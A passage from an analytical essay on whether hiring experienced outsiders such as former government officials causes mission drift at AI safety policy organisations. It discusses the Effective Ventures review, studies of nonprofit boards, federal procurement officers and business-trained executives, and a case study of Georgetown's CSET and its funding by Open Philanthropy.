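Reasonable people can disagree about this, but even if the conventional view is correct, adopting it is the board's decision. If the official let the programme change without that decision, donors who had paid for work on loss of control could fairly complain.

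### What employers look for

The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot want candidates who have engaged with AI risk seriously enough to explain, from their own perspective, why the work matters. Ideally, candidates' career choices also reflect this conviction. Those choices are harder to fake than words, but someone who spent fifteen years in government may never have had the chance to work on AI. "AI risk" is also too broad a topic, because a candidate who worries only about biological weapons could give a sincere and moving answer, and the employer would learn nothing about how they would treat loss of control.

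Employers make many decisions too fast for such questions. One organization in the interviews received 670 applications for a single post, and reported times for reading an application ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes. A reader can recognize the name of a fellowship in 30 seconds but can't judge what the applicant believes. Three organizations said they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field, and nine applicants did not know which signals mattered. Someone who matches candidates with employers described a request to screen for "taste" and "judgment", with no shared definition of either.

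One hiring manager in the same interviews routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance. With that many candidates, an employer may not have to choose between experience and shared priorities, though there would surely be fewer candidates for a head of policy with the right contacts.

### The Effective Ventures review

Effective Ventures was a pair of linked charities, one in Britain and one in the United States, that legally housed many effective altruist projects. It had taken money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose collapse in November 2022 exposed a huge fraud. Zachary Robinson became chief executive of the American charity soon afterwards, and he described the crisis in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). One of his lessons was that effective altruist organizations often underrate experience compared with intelligence and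 shared values.

Robinson applied this more to some jobs than to others. An accountant needs expertise above all, because most charities can use standard methods and even a very bright amateur will get them wrong. Researchers who choose between causes need to share the organization's values, because those values determine the choice. Robinson put lawyers in between. By this reasoning, a head of policy is probably closer to the researchers, since the job includes deciding which problems the institute should work on.

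A commenter called Ben said he had also believed in outside experts and wanted Effective Ventures to hire more of them. To prove the point, he had made a spreadsheet of every major problem he knew of at the organization and noted whether having experts from outside effective altruism had helped. To his dismay, the result was "pretty equivocal". Outsiders had done better than insiders in some cases and worse in about as many. Ben concluded that he saw no reason in the record to favour experience over shared values. He also warned against confusing people who profess to care about the mission with people who sincerely try to do their jobs well.

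A second commenter had done a similar exercise, with similarly mixed results and stark examples on both sides. Robinson thought the two views might be compatible. He wanted expertise to count for more because Effective Ventures and many similar organizations had favored shared values so heavily, but he agreed that shared values matter more in some cases. It is hard to know in advance which cases those are.

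Another participant asked when the experts had arrived. If insiders had created a problem and the organization then called in an outsider, a poor result might be due more to the existing mess than to the outsider. This participant compared it to an American football team built around one style of attack, which may not do well if it brings in a player suited to another. The objection is strong, especially for an organization that spent most of the period in crisis. Someone also asked to see the spreadsheet or a few examples. Without the list of cases, nobody else can check how Ben counted them or whether a few large failures should outweigh many small successes.

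Even a perfect version of the spreadsheet would have measured performance, not drift. An outsider can fix the accounts while slowly changing the mission, or do neither. When someone in the thread raised drift, the reply was that the earlier comment had been about a different issue. To study drift, Ben would have needed to record what each expert wanted the organization to do and what it did a few years later.

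Robinson's account of the lawyers is more relevant. After FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures required central approval for public statements about FTX, because its lawyers repeatedly advised that such statements carried serious legal risk. Its leaders were fairly confident that the policy was too strict. When they pressed the outside lawyers for their reasoning, they often found the advice overly broad, but few people had the time or knowledge to work out what to relax. Robinson believes the policy lost the organization a good deal of trust, though he remains unsure whether it was a mistake.

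The leaders adopted the policy knowingly and began to loosen it within months, so this wasn't mission drift. But it shows how experts with a narrower goal (here, avoiding lawsuits) can shape an organization's conduct when its leaders can't evaluate their advice. Robinson's remedy is an in-house lawyer who shares the organization's aims and knows enough law to question outside counsel. An institute could similarly pair the former official with a committed colleague who knows how bills pass. Such colleagues are scarce, which is part of why the institute wanted the official.

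### Screening for motivation

Most employers try to solve the problem at the interview. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 30 put loss of control first. If the interview passes 80% of those 30 and 40% of the other 70, then 52 people pass and 46% of them have the right priority, a useful improvement on 30%. But if the others learn the right phrases and 70% of them pass, the figure falls to 33%. If half of the committed applicants also fail because they never learned the phrases, it falls to 23%, which is worse than the 30% expected from choosing applicants at random.

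Candidates do adapt in this way. One applicant in the interviews systematically tried different descriptions of the same experience, depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about commitment or competence. This isn't dishonest, but it makes the answers less informative. Recruiters also described applicants whose résumés matched the job description too exactly to be genuine, and who couldn't discuss their supposed experience on a call.

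Screening can also drive good people away. Seven of the 18 applicants came to feel they couldn't keep investing in the move, and five had started their own projects instead. Some may have been a poor fit, but others may have been the committed outsiders that employers say they can't find.

A better interview would ask about the mission instead of the community around it. As one forum commenter pointed out, someone who isn't an effective altruist can believe in an organization's purpose for quite different reasons. An employer could ask which of the three conditions for loss of control the candidate doubts and what evidence would change their mind. It could also give the candidate too small a budget and ask what they would cut. Candidates can prepare for these questions too, but preparing means thinking about the disagreement itself, and a newcomer who has never attended the community's conferences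 can still do well. Former colleagues may be able to describe what the candidate tried to protect when money was short.

Employers in the earlier round of interviews relied heavily on work tests for operations jobs, but these tests measure how well someone does a task, not how highly they rank loss of control. An official who ranks it low can still write an excellent briefing on it.

### Induction courses

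Another idea is to hire for experience and teach the rest. BlueDot offers a free 30-hour course on AI strategy and reports that employers see it as a strong signal of motivation, though BlueDot has an obvious interest in that claim. Thirty hours is a small commitment for someone who wants a job, and the more employers reward the course, the more people will take it to get hired. The course may also teach applicants the phrases that interviewers listen for.

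A course could still change people's minds, but the evidence isn't encouraging. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find the questions that divided them, and neither side moved much. These people had volunteered to examine the disagreement in detail, so a new employee taking a standard course seems even less likely to change their mind. But experienced forecasters with a settled view may be unusually hard to persuade.

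Induction has worked in at least one small case. The effective altruism group in Serbia hired two part-time staff from outside the movement, for marketing and outreach, and had them take its introductory course in their first month. The group was pleased with their work, and one began spreading the movement's ideas among professional contacts. Neither was in charge of strategy, though.

*Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement* proposes a more ambitious program for animal advocacy, which has similar hiring problems. Newcomers would learn the movement's history, main organizations and central disputes, and could spend time on secondment at several organizations. The secondments seem more promising than the lessons, because an employer could see what someone chooses to work on. One applicant to AI safety jobs suggested a similar model, the former Presidential Management Fellowship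 in the US government, which gave people two paid years to find out whether they and an agency suited each other. An employer would learn far more in two years than in an interview, but an institute that needs someone to influence a vote in six months can't wait that long. A recruit who knows they are on trial may also wait until it ends to pursue their own priorities.

### Limits on promotion and tasks

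An employer that can't identify or change a recruit's priorities can try to limit their influence by capping how far they can be promoted. One forum commenter thought this was fine for accountants, but it causes resentment in most other jobs. If the recruit applies for a better post and loses it to a less qualified colleague whose priorities match the employer's, both will know that priorities decided it. The commenter also noted that once an organization has brought someone into the field, a different employer may hire them for the kind of job they were unsuited to. A cap doesn't work for a head of policy, who has that influence from the start.

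A related proposal is to assign people by task. A post in an online discussion among animal advocates argued that money was growing faster than the supply of committed people, so organizations should be cautious about assigning them to work that is easy to monitor, which someone who doesn't share the movement's values could do instead. In reply, *Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement* questions the shortage, since many organizations get more qualified applicants than they have openings. It also argues that committed staff are useful in any job because they tend to accept lower pay, stay when funding dips and challenge bad decisions. But it, too, favors special care with leadership and with work that is hard to monitor.

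For some jobs the division works well. A conference team in Utrecht hired a professional event manager who had never heard of effective altruism and was delighted with her. Anyone could check whether the rooms were booked, and the job didn't require her to decide what the conference was for.

Institutes want former officials for work that is very hard to monitor. The board can check whether a former official met a committee's staff, but not which parts of a bill the official gave up to save the rest. If the institute limited the official to tasks it could easily check, it would lose most of what it was paying for.

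The organization could instead hire the official as an outside adviser for one bill. Robinson would accept less commitment from outside lawyers than from in-house ones, as long as they have more expertise. The same could apply here, since an adviser doesn't hire deputies or write next year's budget. But committee staff take the official's calls because they know and trust the official, and an adviser with several other clients may not want to use up that goodwill for this one.

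## What happens when other mission-driven organizations bring in outsiders?

Employers in AI safety can't reliably find out a candidate's priorities in an interview, so it would help to know how often outsiders change an organization. Nobody seems to have followed former officials into policy groups and measured what happened to the groups' work. Researchers have instead studied business executives on charity boards, civil servants who belong to the opposite party from the president, chief executives with business degrees, and paid staff in protest movements. All of these people differ from a head of policy at an AI institute, some a great deal.

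### Business executives on nonprofit boards

Wang and Elfenbein (2026), in *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, used tax returns from 2010 to 2021 to follow 5,442 American nonprofits that appointed a business executive to the board after at least two years without one. They defined executives broadly, as people in a large database of careers who had held a position in a private company or partnership, including law firms and consultancies. They counted only unpaid directors who stayed on the board into the following year.

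Wang and Elfenbein compared nonprofits that appointed an executive to their board with similar nonprofits that added a new director in the same year but never had an executive on the board. Comparing each nonprofit only with its own past would be misleading, because a charity that can attract an executive may already be growing. They used each nonprofit's sector, state, finances, staff numbers and age to estimate how likely it was to appoint an executive, then paired nonprofits with nearly the same likelihood and similar revenue. They also left out any nonprofit that had changed its mission statement in the two years before the appointment.

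Each result is a difference between two changes. For instance, if contributions rose by 15% at the nonprofits with a new executive and by 3% at their counterparts, the study would report an increase of about 12%. The main results average over the year of the appointment and the two years after it:

| Outcome | Change compared with similar nonprofits |
|---|---|
| Contributions | up about 12% |
| Total revenue | up about 10% |
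| Spending on programmes | up about 4.5% |
| Average pay of the five top employees | up about 4.6% |
| Programmes' share of all spending | no detectable change |
| Chance of having revised the mission statement | up 16.5 percentage points |
| Distance of the statement from its earlier text | up 3 to 4 points out of 100 |
| Chance of having started a new programme | up 1.4 percentage points |

Contributions jumped in the same year as the appointment, which is fast for a volunteer who has just joined. Executives may bring in donations at once, but a board that already planned to grow might also have recruited an executive to help. Matching can't rule this out, and Wang and Elfenbein acknowledge that the two groups may differ in unobserved ways, such as the strength of the board's existing contacts.

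### Why rewording is weak evidence

About one extra nonprofit in six revised its mission statement. The average text hardly changed, but that average includes all the nonprofits that revised nothing. If the extra revisions account for all of the extra change, those statements changed by about 20 points each, which sounds like a serious rewrite.

A nonprofit may substantially rewrite its mission statement without changing its work. The statements come from tax returns, and a new director with a background in law or marketing might simply ask for a clearer one. A charity with 10% more revenue also has more to describe. New programmes are better evidence of changed work, and about one extra nonprofit in 70 added them.

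An organization can also change its work without changing its mission statement, as the institute in the earlier example did when it slid towards papers on chips. A revised statement may even be evidence against drift, because somebody decided openly on the new words. So a study of mission statements will pick up open changes of direction and many edits that only polish the wording, but will probably miss the quiet change that worries founders most.

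The programme share of spending has a similar limitation, because it separates programmes from management and fundraising but not from one another. If an institute spent 80% of its budget on tests for loss of control one year and 80% on papers about chips the next, this measure would not change. When Wang and Elfenbein required an extra year of earlier records, which cut the sample to 3,250 nonprofits, the share fell slightly, though chance could explain the fall.

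Donors did not seem to mind the new statements. Among nonprofits that had appointed an executive, contributions grew more at those that revised their statements than at those that didn't. But the tax returns show only total contributions, so donors who cared about the old purpose may have left while others took their place. In AI safety, where one foundation probably provides most of the money, the total would mostly reflect what that foundation thought of the change.

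### From a charity's board to a policy team

The study suggests that an outside director can bring money into a nonprofit without changing how it divides spending between programmes and overheads. It is less clear how much this applies to the former official. A director can vote to change the mission but usually spends little time on the work, while a head of policy can't vote on it but writes the proposals, talks to legislators and hires the deputies. A director probably has less effect on daily work, so modest results for directors are only slightly reassuring about a head of policy.

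The study also provides almost no evidence about people from government. Wang and Elfenbein point out that their comparison group, charities that did not appoint an executive, includes those that appointed senior officials or military leaders. If these appointees change charities as much as executives do, the study understates the overall effect of bringing in outsiders.

Many of the executives already had ties to the organizations they joined. Wang and Elfenbein interviewed nonprofit executives and founders, who said that boards often choose from their existing donors and volunteers, and that many boards prefer candidates who have already spent two or three years on a committee. An institute that hires a government official has no such record by which to judge the candidate.

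Two years is also too short to show much of the drift that people fear from senior recruits, in which each round of hiring moves the organization a little further from its mission. If a round takes 18 months, the new director has seen one round and perhaps the start of another.

### Working for a mission one does not share

Records from the American federal government are better evidence of how people behave at work than mission statements or revenue, because the government's priorities shift whenever the presidency changes party, while most of its staff stay. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) linked personnel records to voter registrations and to the contracts that more than 15,000 procurement officers handled. They compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with those under a president of the other party,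 so differences in skill between officers can't explain the result.

The average contract ran over its expected cost by 18.6%. A mismatch between officer and president added about one percentage point, or 6% of the usual overrun. Most of the effect came from contracts worth more than $25,000, where it was 1.8 points, or an extra $18,000 on a $1 million contract. Among contracts expected to take a long time, those of mismatched officers also ran later. The effect was about the same size for Democrats and Republicans.

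Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that mismatched officers had heavier workloads, harder contracts or worse chances of promotion. They think morale is the most likely cause. In a large survey of federal employees, people who were probably Democrats reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their agency's mission under a Democratic president. This evidence is weaker because the survey was anonymous and did not ask about party, so the researchers inferred party from each person's department, sex and minority status.

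The size of the effect is fairly reassuring for an AI institute. It is less reassuring that the effect is concentrated in the larger contracts, which leave more to the officer's judgement, because a head of policy has more discretion than any procurement officer. The study also measures how well people did a job that someone else had defined, so it can't show whether a mismatched head of policy would redefine the job.

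The officers also never applied to work for that president; they were already in their jobs when the mission changed. The original staff of an AI institute may be in the same position. If the former official shifts the programme's focus towards China, researchers who joined to work on loss of control will be serving priorities they don't share, and their work may suffer too. A board that looks only at the recruit's performance would miss this effect on the original staff.

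*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida et al., 2018) found that more competent federal offices had fewer delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiated contracts. An institute that rejects a competent official because their priorities differ from its own could therefore lose more than it gains.

Presidents insist on shared priorities mainly in senior jobs. Political appointees hold only about 0.24% of federal jobs, and they are 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. The party mix of the career civil service barely changes with elections. A head of policy would count as an appointee by the standard that Zachary Robinson applied at Effective Ventures.

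Mismatches did much more damage in an experiment that created them on purpose. During the 2012 presidential election, Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, randomly assigned 207 participants at an American college to address and stuff letters for either Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign. In 15 minutes, people working for the candidate they supported completed 15.6 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.1 completed by people working for the other side. At least a quarter of the mismatched participants did nothing, and people who did nothing accounted for much of the gap. Among those who did some work, the gap was 19%.

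Mismatched participants produced 43% less than people who had no strong preference, while matched ones produced about a quarter more, so opposing the mission affected output more than supporting it did. Everyone received $20, and some also received 50 cents or a dollar per letter. The extra pay raised output by 86% among the mismatched and by only 13% among the matched, which made up for much of the effect of mismatch.

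Carpenter and Gong also placed participants and candidates on the same seven-point political scale. People one step away from their candidate worked about as hard as people at the same point, while those four steps away completed about seven fewer letters. The former official is not the institute's opponent in the way that a Romney supporter was Obama's. Someone who takes loss of control seriously but puts misuse first may be only one step away from the institute.

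Paying participants for each letter worked because letters are easy to count. A bonus for each hearing would probably get the institute more hearings, but the theory of unmeasured tasks predicts that harder questions could get less attention as a result. The participants also couldn't change what the letters said, so this experiment, too, measures only effort, not the direction of the work. Real recruits have also chosen to apply, and the most strongly opposed people presumably don't.

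Commitment also has drawbacks. In *Party Activists As Campaign Advertisers*, Enos and Hersh found that campaign workers tended to raise issues that were not central to the voters they were trying to persuade. A 25-year-old who has worked on almost nothing but loss of control could make the same mistake when speaking to a committee.

### When the outsider is in charge

A chief executive can change what everyone else does, whatever their morale. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, studied companies that appointed a chief executive with a business degree. Within five years, wages fell by 6% in the United States and 3% in Denmark compared with companies under other managers, and workers' share of company income fell by 5 and 3 percentage points respectively. The companies had no higher output, investment or employment growth.

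A board that had already decided to hold down pay might deliberately choose such a manager. Acemoglu and colleagues partly addressed this by studying cases where the previous manager had retired or died. A death is rarely connected to a plan to cut wages, but the board still picks the successor.

People who want to cut wages might be more likely to study business. To test this in Denmark, Acemoglu and colleagues used the influence of role models on what students chose to study. They concluded that the effect came from practices and values managers acquired during their business education, not from the kind of person who enrols.

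This is strong evidence that a leader's training can change how an organization divides its resources while its official purpose stays the same. It isn't evidence of mission drift, because paying high wages isn't an ordinary company's mission, and the owners may have welcomed the change. A chief executive also has far more power over pay than a head of policy has over an institute's programme. The finding would apply best to a former official who becomes the institute's director, but even then, fifteen years in government may teach quite different habits from a business degree.

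The reassuring results for charity boards cover only two years after the appointment, so the five-year window is a reason to be careful with them. More hopefully, if education can change what managers value, an institute could in principle teach a recruit its own priorities, though a degree takes years and BlueDot's course takes 30 hours.

### Professional leaders in social movements

Social movements are closer to AI policy groups because they try to change laws, and some have decades of history. The American abortion-rights group NARAL started in 1969, when many local groups relied on direct action and street theatre. *The Pro-Choice Movement* (Staggenborg, 1995) follows the movement from a small group of activists, through the legalization of abortion in 1973, to the large organizations of the 1980s, and examines the role of professional leaders and formal structures.

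Becoming more professional helped NARAL to keep going and to use tactics such as lobbying and litigation, according to a 1988 study by Staggenborg, as reported in ScioWire's *Movement and countermovement mobilization in the us abortion conflict*, an automated summary of later research. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) describes a wider trend in which professional organizations helped movements to survive but were also associated with less innovation in tactics and strategy.

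Professionals don't always drive out volunteers. Kleidman (1994) compared studies of the civil rights, women's, environmental and other movements and found three patterns, only one of which was the erosion of volunteer activism.

NARAL changed its methods and kept its goal, which is encouraging for an institute that wants to become more professional. But someone who runs campaigns for a living may have believed in the cause for decades, so these studies are better evidence about paid, experienced staff than about staff with different priorities. Donors can also easily check whether an abortion-rights group still supports legal abortion, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an AI institute's paper on chip exports still serves the institute's original purpose.

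An organization's methods can also affect its agenda. Lobbyists work mostly on bills that legislators are already considering. If none of those bills deals with loss of control, a team of lobbyists will have little to do on that issue, however much they care about it. NARAL's experience doesn't settle whether methods have this effect, because abortion was already a public controversy.

### Managers, money and the mission

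Much early research on nonprofits warned that business methods would pull charities away from their missions. *Breaking Good?* (Meyer, 2025) reviews three decades of this work and finds that the older evidence came largely from American case studies. Newer and larger surveys, several of them European, are more favourable to these methods. In a survey of 521 Swiss nonprofits, those that managed their strategy more systematically had less mission drift. Surveys in Flanders and Vienna linked professional management with more advocacy and better services.

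Meyer explains the Swiss result by arguing that an organization can stay faithful to a mission only if it has clearly stated one, which nonprofits usually do when they work out a strategy together. This gives an AI institute a reason to agree on its priorities in writing before the official arrives. Planning can also make an organization rigid. In a study that followed 200 nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2005 to 2015, those with a strategic plan were less likely to become insolvent but also less responsive to their communities' needs.

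These surveys rely heavily on what nonprofits report about themselves, and a director who has let the mission slide may not have noticed. The Swiss survey also used a convenience sample. The most important weakness is that the surveys cover management practices, which an organization can adopt without hiring anyone from outside.

*Nonprofit Organizations Becoming Business-Like* (Maier, Meyer and Steinbereithner, 2014), an earlier review of 599 works, distinguishes staff with a background in business management from professionals in a subject such as medicine or social work, who sometimes resist business methods. Former officials resemble these professionals more than they resemble managers, so even good evidence about managers may not apply to former officials.

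Maier and colleagues also note that professionals may have an interest in standards that require staff like themselves. At the institute, the official might sensibly propose that someone with government experience review every policy paper. This would probably improve the papers, but the institute would then fill its next two openings with former officials to do the reviewing.

Other research suggests that money can cause drift without any outsider being involved. *More Easy to Serve Inc* (Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nonprofit executives in Belgium, Sweden and the United States about "creaming", or favouring clients who are easy to help over those with more complex needs. One in five reported doing it to some extent, and the true figure may be higher because executives are likely to be reluctant to admit it. Creaming was more common among nonprofits that faced stronger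 competition for resources or did more commercial business.

Suykens and colleagues also describe earlier studies that show how this happens. Job programmes in Britain and Germany paid providers by results, so some providers concentrated on the people who were easiest to place. One manager openly described identifying the people they couldn't help and ignoring them. In Canada, service providers wanted to help more people without hiring more staff, so they offered only standard services for easy cases and referred complex ones elsewhere.

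These providers all moved away from the people who most needed help, without needing a newcomer with different values to cause it. An AI institute short of money could drift in a similar way by choosing subjects on which legislators already want advice, whoever its head of policy is.

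## Did Washington think tanks led by former officials drift?

Some Washington think tanks are closer comparisons for an AI policy institute than charity boards or procurement officers are. In 2019 a foundation worried about catastrophic risk from AI funded a new one, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), directed by a former intelligence official. Critics have since accused CSET of feeding rivalry with China. Others have accused the foundation of nearly the opposite, distracting Washington with talk of human extinction.

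### What the foundation paid for

The foundation was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) explains the decision and recommends $55 million over five years for policy analysis on security and emerging technologies, starting with AI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) mentions another $42 million in 2021, but the foundation's own records list $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, which it also announced separately. Together with the 2019 grant, the amounts in the foundation's records total $101.92 million, consistent with CSET's announcement of a total above $100 million.

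The foundation hoped that better advice would make officials more careful, and its reasons had little to do with beating China. It agreed with Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette* that national security officials often care too much about technological superiority. A country with the best technology can still have an accident with it, or suffer what Danzig calls emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than any one part, such as an arms race in which each side strikes early for fear of losing its weapons. Open Philanthropy counted both among the most important risks from advanced AI, and thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse.

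CSET's goals were more conventional. It planned to brief policymakers, prepare people for policy jobs and assess technology around the world, "with particular focus on developments in countries of interest to U.S. policy communities", a phrase that would have made readers in 2019 think of China.

The founding staff's backgrounds suited those goals. Jason Matheny, the first director, had run the American intelligence community's research agency. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at a branch of the CIA, Dewey Murdick had worked in intelligence research and homeland security, and Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber policy planning at the Pentagon. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy itself, then spent a period in Beijing studying Chinese AI.

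Open Philanthropy believed that Matheny, unlike the former official in the earlier example, broadly shared its priorities. He had worked in global health for years, and the foundation thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It also checked his reputation with leaders in defence and intelligence. It considered his mix of shared priorities and government experience unique, and warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

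The foundation also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and bring on premature regulation. Four years later, the foundation's spokesperson defended rules for the most advanced models in comments to Politico. A funder's views can change a lot during a grant, and a think tank whose views stayed the same would then appear to drift away from the funder.

### What CSET set out to do

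Georgetown University promised analysis of the "national security implications of emerging technologies" in its launch announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. In the university's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, Matheny divided the work into three streams. The first was scientific and industrial competitiveness, which meant measuring what different countries could do in AI. The second was talent and knowledge, including trade policy, workforce policy and protection against theft. The third was how AI would affect other strategic technologies, and how competing nations could avoid accidents and miscalculation.

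Only part of one stream addressed the dangers the foundation had stressed, and Matheny did not present even those as machines escaping control. He said people should worry more about how easily AI systems broke than about how powerful they were. In his view, the systems were more likely to lead to "digital Flubber" (after the bouncing goo in a film comedy) than to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

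That was a fair description of AI in 2019, though it may also have been a choice of framing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of the AI race idea, notes that Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford, so he knew the case for worrying about more capable systems. Either way, a donor who read the interview had no reason to expect a think tank devoted to loss of control.

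### The charge that CSET fed the rivalry with China

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argues that the restrictions gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. Its evidence is that senior White House officials in a position to shape the rules had been at CSET and had written there about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI.

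Transformer repeats a similar finding from *WIRED*, which traced key work on the controls to several people who had been at both CSET and the White House's science office. It names Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. This is good evidence that CSET had influence, but weaker evidence that it directed anything. CSET was founded partly to prepare people for government, but once there they worked for the president.

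American fears of losing an AI race to China predate CSET. Transformer dates them to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, also before CSET existed, that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. Transformer attributes the spread of the idea mainly to industry. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used it to argue for more military spending on AI, and investors used it to oppose a Californian safety bill. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy.

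Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation that launched CSET. That's a reason to be a little careful about its view that industry is more to blame, although it also says the foundation and its grantees played a part.

Its most awkward finding for AI safety organizations is that the export controls came partly from people who took artificial general intelligence seriously and believed that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Someone who is very worried about powerful AI can therefore conclude that their own side must build it first.

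### The charge that the same money pushed extinction

A year after the chip controls, Politico complained that Open Philanthropy's money was making Washington focus on the wrong dangers. The foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It had also given tens of millions of dollars to think tanks, including CSET. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to existential danger would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

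CSET was included mainly because of its funding and because Murdick, by then its director, had testified to Congress about AI's long-term risks. Its spokesperson replied that CSET had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasized real-world harms as well as long-term risks. Open Philanthropy said many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

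Both charges could be partly true. Jacobin covers what former CSET staff did with export rules, and Politico covers what the foundation's grantees told Congress. CSET's staff was large enough to supply examples for either charge. But neither article measures how much of CSET's work went to each subject, or compares that work with the founding documents. The articles are about whether CSET did harm, which is a separate question from drift, because a think tank can do exactly what its founders planned and still leave the world worse off.

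### Helen Toner's account

Former officials ran CSET for its first six years. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, took over from Murdick as interim director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She was still interim when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but CSET's staff profile, *Helen Toner*, now lists her as executive director.

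Three weeks after her appointment, Toner discussed the export controls with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. CSET's analysis had influenced the controls, but in her view the sound case was for restricting the machines that make chips, because China could not easily replace them. Policymakers then turned to the chips themselves, which she considers a mistake, and handled the restrictions on machines badly. Hardly anyone agreed on what the controls were for. Hurting China was one of the few aims both parties could support, so a policy could pass without a clearer aim.

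Toner also rejects the language of a race, because a race ends when someone wins, whereas competition over AI may simply continue. Treating it as winner-take-all makes risky trade-offs look obviously right. Her reasoning is close to the foundation's in 2019, and it doesn't fit the picture of CSET as a lobby for confrontation. But she was speaking with three years of hindsight, on a podcast popular with people who worry about AI, so her remarks are weak evidence of what CSET staff said to officials in 2020.

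In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner said that she came from the AI safety community, but that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AI as capable as people is coming soon). CSET had studied how AI systems improve with scale and how to test them for dangerous behaviour, but had done little work on artificial general intelligence. She was hiring someone to work on the most advanced systems and hoped to do more on them.

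Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Toner, said the big funders had ignored China for years. He thought only someone they trusted as much as Matheny could have persuaded them to pay for a think tank on the subject. Schneider had made the same case himself without success. Toner neither confirmed nor denied his claim about Matheny, but she recalled that AI people in 2017 saw no reason to talk about a race with China.

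If Schneider is right, this is the closest case on record to what people fear from senior recruits, because an official with high standing persuaded a foundation to shift money towards competition with China. But the official argued for this openly, before the grant, to the people who controlled the money. They were entitled to change their minds, and they published their reasons for doing so.

### Applying the four checks

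Identifying drift first requires a record of an organization's original purpose, and CSET's record is unusually good. Its name included "security," and competitiveness was the first stream of work that Matheny described. Judged by its stated purpose, CSET chose this focus openly at the start and did not drift into it. The officials were also there from the beginning, so there was no earlier purpose for them to change.

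Whether CSET has served the foundation's purpose is harder to assess, because the foundation wanted officials to care less about superiority. In 2025 CSET held a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". The title seems to conflict with that aim, though CSET may have chosen it to attract people who would not come to hear about accidents. Danzig seems not to mind, since he is listed as having given CSET between $1,000 and $14,999 that year.

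Open Philanthropy had a good chance to object in August 2021, when it gave CSET another $38.92 million, particularly for its work on security and AI. By then CSET had been writing about chip export controls for at least a year. The foundation gave the money even though Matheny, whose departure was supposed to prompt a review, had left. Murdick was already director when CSET announced the larger grant. Open Philanthropy seems to have knowingly approved of CSET's papers, but it may not have foreseen the export controls that upset Jacobin, which came more than a year later.

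To see whether the output changed, one can set the 2019 plan beside CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026):

| Stream in 2019 | Work in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Scientific and industrial competitiveness | A study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts of the Chinese military; updates to a tool that maps chip supply chains |
| Talent and knowledge | A tool showing where cyber and AI workers train and where employers need them; testimony on trade secrets and Chinese technology transfer |
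| Effects on other technologies, accidents and miscalculation | Analysis of AI in cybersecurity; advice on risky biological research; a workshop on AI systems that do AI research |

The match is close. The work most likely to count as a change is CSET's effort to help the American military use AI. CSET says it directly informed the Pentagon's adoption of AI in 2025, and it planned to study what holds the military back from adopting it. Matheny's three streams did not include this work, and it is in tension with the foundation's worry about superiority. Still, it is national security analysis, and Toner openly lists responsible military adoption among CSET's priorities in her letter at the front of the annual report.

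Not all the early work on competition was hawkish. Toner told Wiblin that in one of its first projects, CSET questioned the common view that skilled immigrants were a security risk. CSET pointed out that many of the people behind America's technology industry were born abroad.

The one clear change was toward giving catastrophic risk higher priority. After Toner took over, CSET reviewed its strategy and decided to expand its work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI. She explained on ChinaTalk that the gap between the systems people could test and the ones they feared had narrowed, so CSET could now study the subject with its usual evidence-based methods. This is adaptation rather than drift, because the leadership announced and explained the decision. It also suggests that a new director can shift a think tank's agenda within months, though AI had improved so much by then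 that Murdick might have made the same decision. A director with other priorities could presumably shift the agenda in another direction just as quickly.

The remaining comparison is with similar organizations that had no former official in charge. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Matheny was one of the commissioners, so this is not good evidence that Washington was moving that way without CSET. Influential people in this field sit on one another's boards and commissions, and a comparison free of such ties may not exist.

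### How much of CSET's work concerns loss of control?

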